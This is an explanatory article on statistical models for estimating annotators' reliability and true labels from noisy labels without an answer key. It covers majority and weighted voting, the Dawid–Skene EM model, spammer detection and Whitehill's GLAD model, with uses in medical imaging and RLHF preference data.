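# Estimating annotator reliability from noisy labels: the Dawid–Skene, Whitehill, Raykar and Welinder models and their use on human feedback for AI

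## The problem: many labels, no answer key

Estimating annotator reliability is a statistical problem that arises when several people sort the same items into categories, disagree, and have no answer key to check against. Methods for solving it use only the pattern of agreement and disagreement in the labels to estimate the right answers and each person's reliability together. Statisticians worked on the problem for patient records in the 1970s, and machine learning researchers took it up around 2009, when it had become cheap to hire strangers over the internet to label images. The problem now also arises with the people and AI models whose judgments are used to train and evaluate AI systems.

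An *item* is the thing to be labeled, such as an X-ray, a sentence, or a pair of answers from a chatbot. An *annotator* labels items and can be a person or an automatic classifier, as Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues note in *Whose Vote Should Count More*. The models assume that each item has a *true label*, a correct answer that nobody observes directly. Sometimes a trusted outside source, such as a laboratory test or an acknowledged expert, supplies a *gold label*, an answer that everyone agrees to treat as correct.

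Medical scans are one example of why gold labels are scarce. In *Learning From Crowds* (2010), Raykar, Yu and colleagues worked on software that classifies suspicious regions in scans as malignant or benign. Only a biopsy can establish which they are, but biopsies are expensive, invasive and potentially dangerous, so developers often train such software on the opinions of several radiologists instead. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a biopsy is sometimes inconclusive.

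Those opinions differ a good deal. For *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011), four experienced radiologists read each of 1,018 chest scans, first alone and then again with the other three's anonymised marks. At least one radiologist marked 2,669 lesions as nodules of 3 millimetres or more. All four did so for only 928 (34.7%). Oversight can hardly explain all of the disagreement, since each radiologist had seen what the others marked. Researchers usually produce a reference standard from such annotations by some form of voting. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a 2026 study, three physicians independently annotated 30 cases. Any lesion that at least two of them had marked went into the standard, and they met to discuss those that only one had marked. The result served as the ground truth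 for judging other physicians and an AI system.

In online labelling, the obstacle is money. Services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk let anyone hire thousands of workers to label images or text for small payments, but paying an expert to check every item would cancel the savings. The workers' performance can vary widely, and some may be malicious. Welinder, Branson and colleagues write in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* that the common wisdom was to collect several labels for each item and take the majority label.

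Much of the labelling behind present-day chatbots consists of comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer of a language model shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better, a judgment called a *preference comparison*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many models. Asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer answer. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score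 higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The pair of answers is the item, and a judgment such as "the second is better" is the label. An annotator's mistakes affect the scores and, through them, the behaviour of the finished system.

These labels are noisy too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same PRISM annotator had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. For the median annotator, more than half of the pairs were inconsistent. Some of those gaps may reflect real differences between the prompts, but the inconsistency was not limited to a few careless annotators. Replacing people with AI models does not remove the disagreement. On BeaverTails, a dataset of safety judgments, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that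 any two AI annotators gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the samples, even when both came from the same family of models.

### Weighting the votes

*Majority vote* takes the label that most annotators gave and counts every annotator equally. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters decide independently, and each has the same probability above one half of being right, then the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time reach 64.8% by majority, and seven reach 71.0%.

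The problem is the condition that all voters are equally good. Raykar and colleagues imagine one true expert among novices who share a mistake. Majority vote then favours the novices because there are more of them. For example, suppose annotators A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. We also assume that their mistakes are *conditionally independent*, so we can multiply their probabilities. This means that among items with the same true label, knowing that A got an item wrong doesn't change the probability that B or C got it wrong too.

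| Who is right | Probability | Majority vote | A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 | right | right |
| A and one of B and C | 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432 | right | right |
| only A | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 | wrong | right |
| B and C, not A | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 | right | wrong |
| only B or only C | 0.1 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.048 | wrong | wrong |
| nobody | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016 | wrong | wrong |

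Majority vote is right with probability 0.324 + 0.432 + 0.036 = 0.792, while A alone is right with probability 0.900. Adding two annotators who are both better than chance lowers accuracy by almost eleven percentage points.

The whole loss comes from items on which B and C outvote A. Suppose A answers 1 and the other two answer 0. The probability of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the true label is 1, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is 0. Each of these numbers is a *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under a hypothesis. If 1 and 0 are equally common among the items, 1 is therefore four times as probable as 0, and A is right with probability 80% despite being in the minority.

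The same calculation works for any number of annotators. The *odds* of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Write z_i for the true label of item i and p_j for the accuracy of annotator j. If the two classes are equally common, the odds that z_i is 1 start at 1 to 1. Each annotator who answers 1 multiplies them by p_j/(1−p_j), and each who answers 0 divides them by the same amount. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

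log odds that z_i = 1  =  Σ_j (±1) × log(p_j / (1 − p_j))

with a plus sign for each annotator who answered 1 and a minus sign for each who answered 0. This is a weighted vote. The weight of annotator j is the *log odds* of that annotator being right, and the answer is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative.

No other way of combining the labels can do better, because the sign of the sum gives the more probable answer for every possible set of labels. A different rule must choose the less probable answer for at least one set. It will be wrong more often on that set and can't do better on any other.

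With natural logarithms, A's weight is log 9 = 2.20, and B and C each have a weight of log 1.5 = 0.41. B and C together have only 0.81, so A always decides the weighted vote, which is right 90% of the time. B and C still affect how confident one should be in the result. If both agree with A, the probability that A's answer is correct rises to about 95%, and if both disagree, it falls to 80%.

Weak annotators can still improve a weighted vote. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) considers a group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. One of the strong members alone is right 90.0% of the time, a simple majority of all five 87.7%, and the weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the two strong members when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't. In another example, with accuracies of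 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best rule is to follow the most accurate member, but if the 0.55 rises to 0.65, simple majority becomes the best rule. Each person's weight depends only on their own accuracy and changes smoothly with it, but the best rule switches abruptly once the two smaller weights add up to more than the largest.

An annotator with exactly 50% accuracy gets a weight of zero. Below 50% the weight is negative, so an annotator who is wrong nine times out of ten is as useful as A, as long as one knows to reverse the answers. When all annotators have the same accuracy and it is above 50%, their weights are equal and the rule reduces to majority vote.

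Berend and Kontorovich, in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to the economists Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. Shapley and Grofman also proved it, then learned that specialists in pattern recognition had known the mathematics for years. Berend and Kontorovich point out that the result assumes equally common classes and independence. The first assumption is easy to relax by adding log(q/(1−q)) to the sum, where q is the proportion of items whose true label is 1. The correction can be large. When only one item in twenty is a 1, an item that A, B and C all label 1 has just a 52% probability of being a 1.

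The accuracy of a majority vote depends on whether the voters' errors are independent, as well as on how accurate each voter is. Shapley and Grofman give an example in which someone has deceived exactly one of three voters, who is therefore always wrong. Nobody knows which voter it is, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. Any given voter is then right 60% of the time, yet the majority is right in 81% of cases, compared with 64.8% for three independent voters of the same accuracy. A unanimous verdict is always wrong, because it must include the deceived voter. If the three voters instead always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right only 60% of the time, the same as a single voter. Real annotators also depart from independence. Raykar and colleagues assume it but admit that it does not hold in general, because almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer,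 so their labels agree on such cases more often than the assumption allows.

### The circular problem

All these calculations assume that the annotators' accuracies are known. Gold labels let us estimate each annotator's accuracy, but a precise estimate takes many gold items. An annotator who gets 80 of 100 right may have a true accuracy from about 72% to 88%, which puts the proper weight between 0.9 and 2.0. Without gold labels, we need the correct answers to estimate the accuracies, but we also need the accuracies to work out the answers. Raykar and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

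Using the majority vote as the answer key gives badly wrong estimates of annotator accuracy in the example with A, B and C. A disagrees with the majority only when B and C both disagree with A, which happens on 18% of items, so A appears to be 82% accurate. B and C each appear to be 76% accurate. The true figures are 90% for A and 60% each for B and C. The estimated accuracies give weights of 1.52 for A and 1.15 each for B and C, so B and C together can still outvote A. The weighted vote therefore gives the same answers as the majority vote, and repeating the procedure changes nothing.

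The scores are off partly because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. This effect shrinks in a large group, and Shapley and Grofman cite a result that agreement with the majority can approximate the right weights very well under reasonable assumptions. It remains a problem in small groups. A study titled *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* compared commercial AI software with eleven radiologists on 50 animal cases. For each finding, it treated the majority opinion of the radiologists and the software together as correct. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in a critique of the same name, object that the software's vote helped determine whether its own reading was correct. There were fewer than six radiologists per case on average, so that vote was a sizeable share of the total.

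It is also not enough to check how often annotators agree with one another, the usual practice in building language datasets. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that two annotators who make the same mistake also agree, and that two who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. When two annotators differ, their rate of agreement doesn't show which of them is better.

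The statistical models estimate the true labels and the annotators' reliabilities together, by finding the reliabilities that make the observed labels most probable. This works only under certain conditions on the annotators and on who labels what. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate how often each annotator gives each possible label for each true answer, which separates bias towards one answer from general inaccuracy. Whitehill and colleagues add the difficulty of the item, so that an error on a hard image lowers an annotator's estimated reliability less than an error on an easy one. Raykar and colleagues add measurable features of the items, and train a classifier in the same step that estimates the annotators' reliabilities. Welinder and colleagues allow annotators to attend to different aspects of an item,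 so that one person can be good at telling ducks from geese and poor at telling ducks from grebes.

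## Error rates for each annotator: the Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model assumes that each item belongs to class k with probability q_k, the proportion of all items in that class. Each annotator who sees the item then gives a label, with probabilities that depend only on the annotator and the item's true class.

An annotator's *confusion matrix* is the table of these probabilities. Suppose a fourth annotator, D, joins A, B and C from the earlier example and has this matrix:

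| True label | D answers 1 | D answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

θ_j(k, m) is the probability that annotator j answers m when the true label is k. Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct answer. With two classes, 0 and 1, two numbers describe the whole matrix. *Sensitivity*, s_j, is the probability of answering 1 when the truth is 1, and *specificity*, t_j, is the probability of answering 0 when the truth is 0. D has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, so D rarely misses a 1 but often mistakes a 0 for a 1.

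Real annotators can also be more accurate on some classes than others. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted the model to five dentists' readings of dental X-rays. Four were highly accurate on healthy teeth but less accurate on decayed ones. The fifth was much better than the others at recognising decay.

The model assumes conditional independence, so if the true label of item i is k, the probability of all its labels together is the product of the separate probabilities. Since nobody knows k, we add up the possibilities and weight each by its class frequency:

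P(labels on item i) = Σ_k q_k × Π_j θ_j(k, l_ij)

The product runs only over the annotators who labelled the item, so it doesn't matter if some of them skipped it. An annotator who labelled it twice contributes two factors. Multiplying these probabilities over all items gives the likelihood of the whole data set:

L = Π_i [ Σ_k q_k × Π_j θ_j(k, l_ij) ]

Fitting the model means finding the class frequencies and confusion matrices that make L as large as possible.

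### Fitting the model with EM

Estimating the annotators' error rates requires the true labels, and vice versa, so *expectation–maximisation* (EM) alternates between two easy steps. One estimates each annotator's error rates by counting, and the other uses Bayes' rule to work out the probable true labels. EM keeps a probability T_i(k) that item i belongs to class k, rather than committing to one answer for each item.

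1. **Start.** Set T_i(k) to the share of item i's labels that are k. An item with three votes for class 1 and four for class 2 starts with probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7.
2. **M-step.** Estimate each class frequency as the average of T_i(k) over all items. Then estimate each confusion matrix by counting, with every item split between the classes:

   θ_j(k, m) = (sum of T_i(k) over items that j labelled m) / (sum of T_i(k) over all items that j labelled)

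If annotator j labelled the item 2, and its true class is 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 4/7, the label adds 4/7 to j's count of correct 2s and 3/7 to j's count of 2s given to items of class 1.
3. **E-step.** Recalculate the probabilities of the true labels with Bayes' rule. For each class k, multiply q_k by θ_j(k, l_ij) for every annotator j who labelled item i, then divide by the total over all classes so that they add up to 1.
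4. **Repeat** the M-step and the E-step until the estimates stop changing.

In the earlier example, A answers 1 and B and C answer 0. If the current estimates match the annotators' true accuracies and the two classes are equally common, the E-step again gives odds of 4 to 1 that the true label is 1, a probability of 0.8.

If D also answers, a 1 multiplies the odds of 1 by s/(1−t) = 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which raises the probability of 1 to 90%. A 0 multiplies the odds by (1−s)/t = 0.05/0.60, or 1/12. The odds drop from 4 to 1/3, and 0 becomes the more probable answer. D's 0 outweighs A's 1 because D so rarely misses a 1. If we knew only D's overall accuracy, which is 77.5% when the classes are equally common, either answer would change the odds by a factor of 3.4, and 1 would remain slightly more probable after a 0 from D.

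Class frequencies can affect the model's estimate as much as the annotators do. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators label an item as class 1 and a more accurate third labels it as class 2. Class 1 makes up 20% of the items, and the model estimates an 11% probability that this item belongs to it. If the two classes were equally common, that probability would be 34%.

EM also avoids the circularity that keeps a repeated weighted vote stuck. Suppose A, B and C label a very large number of items, and EM starts from the vote shares. The first M-step estimates A's accuracy at 72% and B's and C's at 70%, far from the true values of 90% for A and 60% for B and C. But B and C disagree with each other on 48% of items, while each disagrees with A on only 42%. EM can use this difference because it counts uncertain items in fractions. Its estimates move gradually towards the true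 values over many rounds, and Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure".

### Why EM can stop too early

Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. The E-step in effect constructs a simpler curve that touches the log-likelihood at the current estimates and never rises above it. The M-step moves to the top of that curve, where the log-likelihood must be at least as high as before. But the log-likelihood can have several peaks, and because EM never moves downhill, it can stop at a *local maximum*, a point higher than everything near it, even when another peak is higher.

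Some peaks of the likelihood are equally high, because exchanging the names of two classes everywhere in the model leaves the likelihood unchanged. With four classes, there are therefore 24 equally good solutions. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, exclude the solutions that make no sense by requiring, for instance, that each annotator choose the correct label more often than any particular wrong one. Starting from vote shares usually has the same effect, because it initially assumes that most labels are right.

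Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, tested how much EM's starting point matters. They simulated 100 annotators and 1,000 two-class items, and each annotator labelled about a fifth of the items. They started EM either from the majority vote or from a rough estimate of the confusion matrices, calculated from how often the labels of three groups of annotators coincided. After one round, the squared error in the confusion matrices was 5.9 with the majority start and 0.97 with the rough estimate. After ten rounds it was 0.96 for both. On five real data sets, the two starts led to error rates at most about one percentage point apart. Zhang and colleagues proved that starting from their rough estimate leads to nearly optimal estimates if there are enough data, but they did not determine when the majority start does too.

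### The anaesthetists' ratings

Dawid and Skene tried the model on ratings of 45 patients. Five anaesthetists read a standard form about each patient and rated the patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic on a scale from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist rated every form three times, some weeks apart, so each patient has seven ratings.

For most patients, EM assigned the most common rating. It moved patients 2 and 36 from class 3 to class 4 and broke a tie for patient 12. The table shows these three patients and the two others whose classes were most uncertain when Pullin and colleagues refitted the model by a different method.

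| Patient | Anaesthetist 1 | Anaesthetists 2, 3, 4, 5 | Most common | EM in 1979 | Pullin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 36 | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 38 | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Anaesthetist 2's ratings explain the two moves. If we take EM's final labels as true, this anaesthetist gave a 3 to all five class-3 patients and a 4 to all three class-4 patients. The estimated probability that anaesthetist 2 gives a class-3 patient a 4 is therefore zero. Since anaesthetist 2 gave patients 2 and 36 a 4, neither can belong to class 3, whatever the other ratings were. But the estimate is zero only because EM put those two patients in class 4, so the labels and the error rates support each other.

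The opposite solution is self-consistent in the same way. If patients 2 and 36 are in class 3, the only patient left in class 4 is number 11, whom everybody rated 4. Every anaesthetist's estimated probability of giving a class-4 patient a rating of 3 is then zero, so EM can't move patients 2 and 36 back to class 4. EM would stop at either solution, depending on where it started.

The strange result for patient 36 arises because the model can fit a handful of patients too closely, which makes the likelihood favour class 4. The ratings are roughly 15 times more probable under the solution that EM found than under the one that keeps both patients in class 3. Swartz and colleagues connect the result with EM's tendency to stop at local maxima, but EM did not miss the common-sense answer by stopping too early.

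The data include no gold labels, so nobody can check which solution is right. The model may also give anaesthetist 1 too much weight, because it treats this doctor's three ratings of each patient as independent evidence, although someone who misreads a form once may well misread it again for the same reason. For patient 12, all three of the 2s came from anaesthetist 1. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts the model to a single AI annotator that looks at several views of the same tissue slide, and weights the votes so that together they count as one label. Without any true labels, EM still found the annotator's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle.

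### Too many parameters, too few labels

With K classes, each confusion matrix has K rows, and each row has K−1 free entries because it must add up to 1. The model therefore has K(K−1) parameters per annotator, plus K−1 for the class frequencies. For five anaesthetists and four classes, the total is 5 × 12 + 3 = 63, estimated from 315 ratings. With ten classes, each annotator would need 90 parameters. The estimates are least reliable for rare classes. In the EM solution, only three patients belong to class 4, so for four of the anaesthetists the whole class-4 row is estimated from three ratings.

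One remedy is a simpler model. The one-accuracy version, which Zhang and colleagues call the "one-coin" model, gives annotator j a single accuracy p_j for every class and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong labels:

θ_j(k, k) = p_j,  and  θ_j(k, m) = (1 − p_j)/(K − 1) for each wrong label m

The E-step is then a weighted vote in which annotator j has weight log[p_j(K−1)/(1−p_j)]. With two equally common classes, this is the log-odds weight that Berend and Kontorovich discuss. With four classes, an annotator who is right more than 25% of the time gets a positive weight, because the mistakes are spread over three wrong labels. The M-step sets p_j to the average probability that j's answers were correct. Zhang and colleagues proved that this version needs much milder conditions on the number of items than the full model.

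However, a one-accuracy model cannot represent D, or an anaesthetist who often confuses neighbouring classes but never distant ones. An intermediate version allows a different accuracy for each true class but still spreads the errors evenly across the other classes. Pullin and colleagues compared it with the full model on the anaesthetists' ratings, by estimating how well each would predict the ratings of a patient left out of the fit. The full model scored higher by 11.7 units of log-likelihood, with a standard error of 3.2. (They write that the simpler model did better, but their figures show the reverse.) Most of the anaesthetists' errors were one step up or down the scale, a pattern the simpler model cannot represent.

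The other remedy is a *prior*, an assumption about the annotators that has less influence as data accumulate. Pullin and colleagues treat each annotator as having already labelled eight items of each class, 60% of them correctly. Suppose an annotator has labelled only two items of a class, both correctly. Counting alone gives an accuracy of 100%, while adding the prior gives (4.8 + 2)/(8 + 2) = 68%. For an annotator with 190 correct answers out of 200, the prior lowers the estimate only from 95% to 93.7%. This arithmetic is exact when the true labels are known and approximate when the model has to infer them.

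A prior also removes the zeros that determined the classes of patients 2 and 36. Without a prior, an annotator who has never made a particular error is given a probability of zero for it, and a single zero can rule out a class regardless of what the other annotators answered. Passonneau and Carpenter avoid this by adding a small fraction to every count. Pullin and colleagues go further and average over many plausible sets of error rates instead of using only the best one. Their refit gives patient 2 a 98% probability of being in class 3. It gives patient 3 a 60% probability of being in class 2, compared with almost 100% under EM.

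With so few ratings, the choice of prior can decide the answer. Swartz and colleagues tried several priors on the same data. Under one, patient 36 had a 96% probability of belonging to class 3. Under another, which made distant errors less likely than near ones, the probability was 60%, and patient 3 moved narrowly from class 2 to class 1. They recommend comparing results under different priors. A less arbitrary choice is to estimate the prior from the other annotators, so that the estimates for a new annotator start near the group's typical error rates and move away from them as labels accumulate. Pullin and colleagues report that this hierarchical version generally predicts better than the original model.

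Recent projects often combine priors with some gold labels. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for AI models that process sound and video, holds the gold labels fixed during EM and uses them to set each annotator's starting error rates. It had no such estimates for its own experts, so it gave them a prior equivalent to 50 correct answers. That prior assumes the experts are reliable, and a few dozen labels could not override it. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two AI models as annotators. Two annotators are generally too few for the labels alone to determine the error rates, so the results depend heavily on the 400 human-labelled examples used to start EM and on a prior that favoured correct answers.

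### Annotators who answer at random

Some annotators contribute nothing. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a *spammer* as an annotator whose labels are independent of the true labels. With two classes, a spammer is as likely to answer 1 when the truth is 0 as when it is 1. In symbols s_j = 1 − t_j, or

s_j + t_j = 1

A spammer's answers multiply the odds by exactly 1, which leaves them unchanged. With more than two classes, all the rows of a spammer's confusion matrix are the same. The definition does not depend on motive. A spammer may be a bot, someone who isn't looking at the items, or someone who has misunderstood the instructions.

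Accuracy does not reliably identify spammers. If 95% of the items are 0, someone who always answers 0 is right 95% of the time, but their sensitivity is 0 and their specificity is 1, which add up to 1. Raykar and Yu therefore rank annotators by (s_j + t_j − 1)², which is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect annotator. Annotator A scores 0.64, D scores 0.30, and B and C each score 0.04.

An annotator who is wrong nine times out of ten in both classes gets the same score as A, 0.64. EM needs no special treatment for such an annotator, because the low estimates of sensitivity and specificity make the E-step count each answer as evidence for the opposite class. This works only while the other annotators are mostly right. Passonneau and Carpenter note that if too many annotators invert their answers, the model can't separate true labels from false ones.

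One could run EM and then discard everyone whose score is close to zero, but it isn't clear how close is close enough, and the spammers have by then already distorted the estimates for everyone else. Raykar and Yu's algorithm, SpEM, removes them during the fitting. It gives each annotator a prior proportional to

exp[ −λ_j (s_j + t_j − 1)² / 2 ]

which pulls the estimates towards s_j + t_j = 1. The number λ_j sets the strength of the pull. SpEM starts from vote shares with a weak pull on everyone and runs EM until it settles. It then resets each λ_j to a value that is larger the closer the annotator's score is to zero. For a spammer this pull grows from round to round, while for a good annotator it fades away. Once λ_j exceeds a tenth of the number of items that the annotator labelled, SpEM drops the annotator and estimates everything again without them.

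In a simulation, Raykar and Yu mixed five good annotators with up to 100 spammers on 100 items. SpEM identified almost 90% of the spammers, compared with about 40% for ordinary EM followed by a cut-off. SpEM's estimated labels were also better, especially when spammers made up more than 70% of the annotators. With many more items, the advantage in label quality disappeared because ordinary EM then gives random annotators almost no weight.

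Results on real data were similar. On a set of bird photographs, SpEM removed 11 of 39 annotators and reached an accuracy of 91%, against 90% for EM. On three language data sets the two were equally accurate. SpEM is thus mainly useful for deciding which annotators to keep hiring. Raykar and Yu also suggest denying payment to spammers, which is harder to justify for people who have labelled only a few items. In one of their data sets, many annotators had labelled just ten items, and their scores were very uncertain. Raykar and Yu ranked annotators by the lower end of each score's 95% confidence interval, so that nobody could rank highly because of a few lucky answers.

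One low-ranking annotator in a project on economic news was a volunteer the organisers remembered as "quirky", not a spammer in the everyday sense. The volunteer had debated the meaning of the question at length and changed approach at least once. The Dawid–Skene model gives each annotator a single confusion matrix, so it can only average the volunteer's error rates across the different approaches.

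A fixed matrix can also be wrong because of the items. *AGORA* (2026) studies how to combine ratings from AI judges, which are models that assess other models' outputs. The Dawid–Skene model treats each rating level as a separate class. *AGORA* proves that if quality is continuous, some error remains however many items the judges rate. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of items and two groups of annotators, where one matrix per annotator is the wrong description. In this case, the error of majority vote falls exponentially, but the error of the Dawid–Skene model can fall no faster than a power of the number of items.

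## Adding item difficulty: Whitehill's GLAD model

The Dawid–Skene model gives an annotator the same error rates on every item of a class, even when one item is a blurred photograph and another is a sharp one. It therefore underrates annotators who happen to receive harder items. Differences in difficulty also make the independence assumption less plausible, because annotators tend to make mistakes on the same hard items. Whitehill and colleagues address this by giving each item a difficulty parameter. Their model, GLAD ("Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties"), applies to items with two possible labels.

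Annotator j has an *ability* a_j, which can be positive or negative. Item i has an *easiness* b_i, which is always positive, and its *difficulty* is 1/b_i. The probability that the annotator labels the item correctly is

P(l_ij = z_i) = logistic(a_j × b_i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j × b_i))

The logistic function turns log odds into a probability. It gives 50% at zero, approaches 100% for large positive numbers and approaches 0% for large negative ones. The product a_j × b_i is therefore the log odds that the annotator is right, the same quantity that served as a weight in the weighted vote, except that it now changes from item to item. Two annotators and two items give four probabilities of a correct label:

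| | Easy item (b = 2) | Hard item (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 2 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Ability 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

If the more able annotator receives only hard items and the other only easy ones, the more able annotator is right 60% of the time and the other 73%. A model that ignores item difficulty therefore ranks them in the wrong order. GLAD can correct the ranking if other people have labelled the same items, because their disagreements show which items are hard.

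An annotator with an ability of zero is guessing. One with a negative ability is wrong more often than right. At −2, the annotator is right only 2% of the time on the easy item and 40% on the hard one. Such an annotator can tell the classes apart but swaps the labels, either from malice or from a consistent misunderstanding. Whitehill and colleagues call these annotators adversarial in both cases.

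### Fitting the model

GLAD is fitted with EM, like the Dawid–Skene model. The E-step uses the current abilities and easiness values to calculate how probable each true label is. If q is the proportion of items whose true label is 1, then

log odds that z_i = 1  =  log(q/(1−q)) + b_i × Σ_j (±a_j)

with the same signs as in the weighted vote. The easiness multiplies the whole sum. When the classes are equally common the first term is zero, and easiness cannot change which answer wins. GLAD then chooses the label with more total ability behind it, on easy and hard items alike.

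Easiness does directly change the confidence in that answer. A single label from someone with ability 2 gives 98% confidence on the easy item, while the hard item needs eight such labels, all in agreement, to pass 95%. Whitehill and colleagues suggest using these probabilities to decide which images need more labels.

Easiness also affects the answers indirectly, through the estimates of ability. The Dawid–Skene M-step finds the error rates by counting, but no such formula exists for GLAD. The M-step instead uses *gradient ascent*, which repeatedly moves the abilities and easiness values a little in whichever direction raises the expected log-likelihood. In Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Distributed Labeling of Massive Datasets*, a talk about an earlier version of the model, the derivation gives these slopes:

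slope for a_j = Σ_i b_i × [T_i(l_ij) − logistic(a_j × b_i)]

slope for b_i = Σ_j a_j × [T_i(l_ij) − logistic(a_j × b_i)]

T_i(l_ij) is the probability, from the last E-step, that annotator j's label on item i is correct. The bracketed term is the difference between that probability and the one GLAD predicts from the current ability and easiness estimates. If an annotator does better than predicted, their estimated ability goes up.

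The factor b_i in the first slope makes mistakes on hard items count for less. If the annotator with ability 2 gives a label that is certainly wrong, on the easy item it contributes 2 × (0 − 0.98) = −1.96 to the slope, and on the hard item only 0.2 × (0 − 0.60) = −0.12. The mistake on the easy item therefore pushes the ability estimate down about 16 times as strongly. Likewise, in the second slope, a mistake by an able annotator is stronger evidence that an item is hard than a mistake by someone who is often wrong.

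If some true labels are already known, one can set the prior probability of the right answer close to 1 for those items. They then serve as test questions, which improves the estimates of annotator ability and therefore the inferred labels for all the other items. EM took about ten minutes to process a database of a million images on one processor core of the time.

### Why the model needs priors

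The probability of a correct label depends on ability and easiness only through their product. Doubling every ability a_j and halving every easiness b_i leaves every probability unchanged, so the data cannot determine the scale. Whitehill and colleagues set the scale with priors. They give each ability a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and they do the same for the logarithm of each easiness, which keeps easiness positive. A typical item then has an easiness of about 2.7, and an annotator with ability 1 labels it correctly 94% of the time. Because the scale depends on the priors, an ability of 2 in one data set is not directly comparable with an ability of 2 in an unrelated one.

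The priors also determine which class is which. Reversing the sign of every ability and swapping the two classes fits the data equally well, but the prior on ability makes positive values more likely. This constraint is mild, since the prior still gives each annotator about a one-in-six chance of having a negative ability. Anyone who knows that adversaries are rare can use a much stricter prior.

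Without a prior, some estimates would also diverge to infinity. If everyone who labelled an item has positive ability and they all agree, the likelihood keeps rising as the item's easiness increases. GLAD has a separate easiness parameter for each item, so only more labels on that item, not more items, can make its easiness more certain. With two or three labels per item, the easiness estimates depend heavily on the prior.

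Whitehill and colleagues report that the starting point for EM made little difference. Over 50 runs with random starting values, the average accuracy was 85.74%, with a standard deviation of 0.024 percentage points. But all the starting abilities were between 0 and 4, so this experiment did not test whether EM recovers from starting values that treat good annotators as adversaries.

### An exam without an answer key

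The idea of estimating ability and difficulty together comes from *item response theory*, the statistics of exam scoring. Students take the place of annotators and questions the place of items. The simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, is

P(correct) = logistic(ability − difficulty)

A common extension multiplies the difference by a *discrimination*, which measures how sharply a question separates strong students from weak ones. Examiners fit these models with a known answer key, but GLAD has to infer the key as well, and Whitehill and colleagues describe it as an unsupervised version of these models. Psychometricians had already estimated an answer key, abilities, difficulties and guessing biases together by 2003, but with a simulation method that needs much more computing. GLAD's contribution was to do something similar fast enough for very large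 data sets.

Exam models have the same problem with scale. According to *Item-response theory models*, a chapter in the manual for the statistics program Stan, adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty in the Rasch model leaves its predictions unchanged, and priors are one way to resolve this. In a simulated exam with 400 students and 100 questions, the estimates were still fairly sensitive to the choice of prior, even though the answer key was known. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which adapts an exam model to the ratings of AI judges, notes that its model can be rescaled in a similar way.

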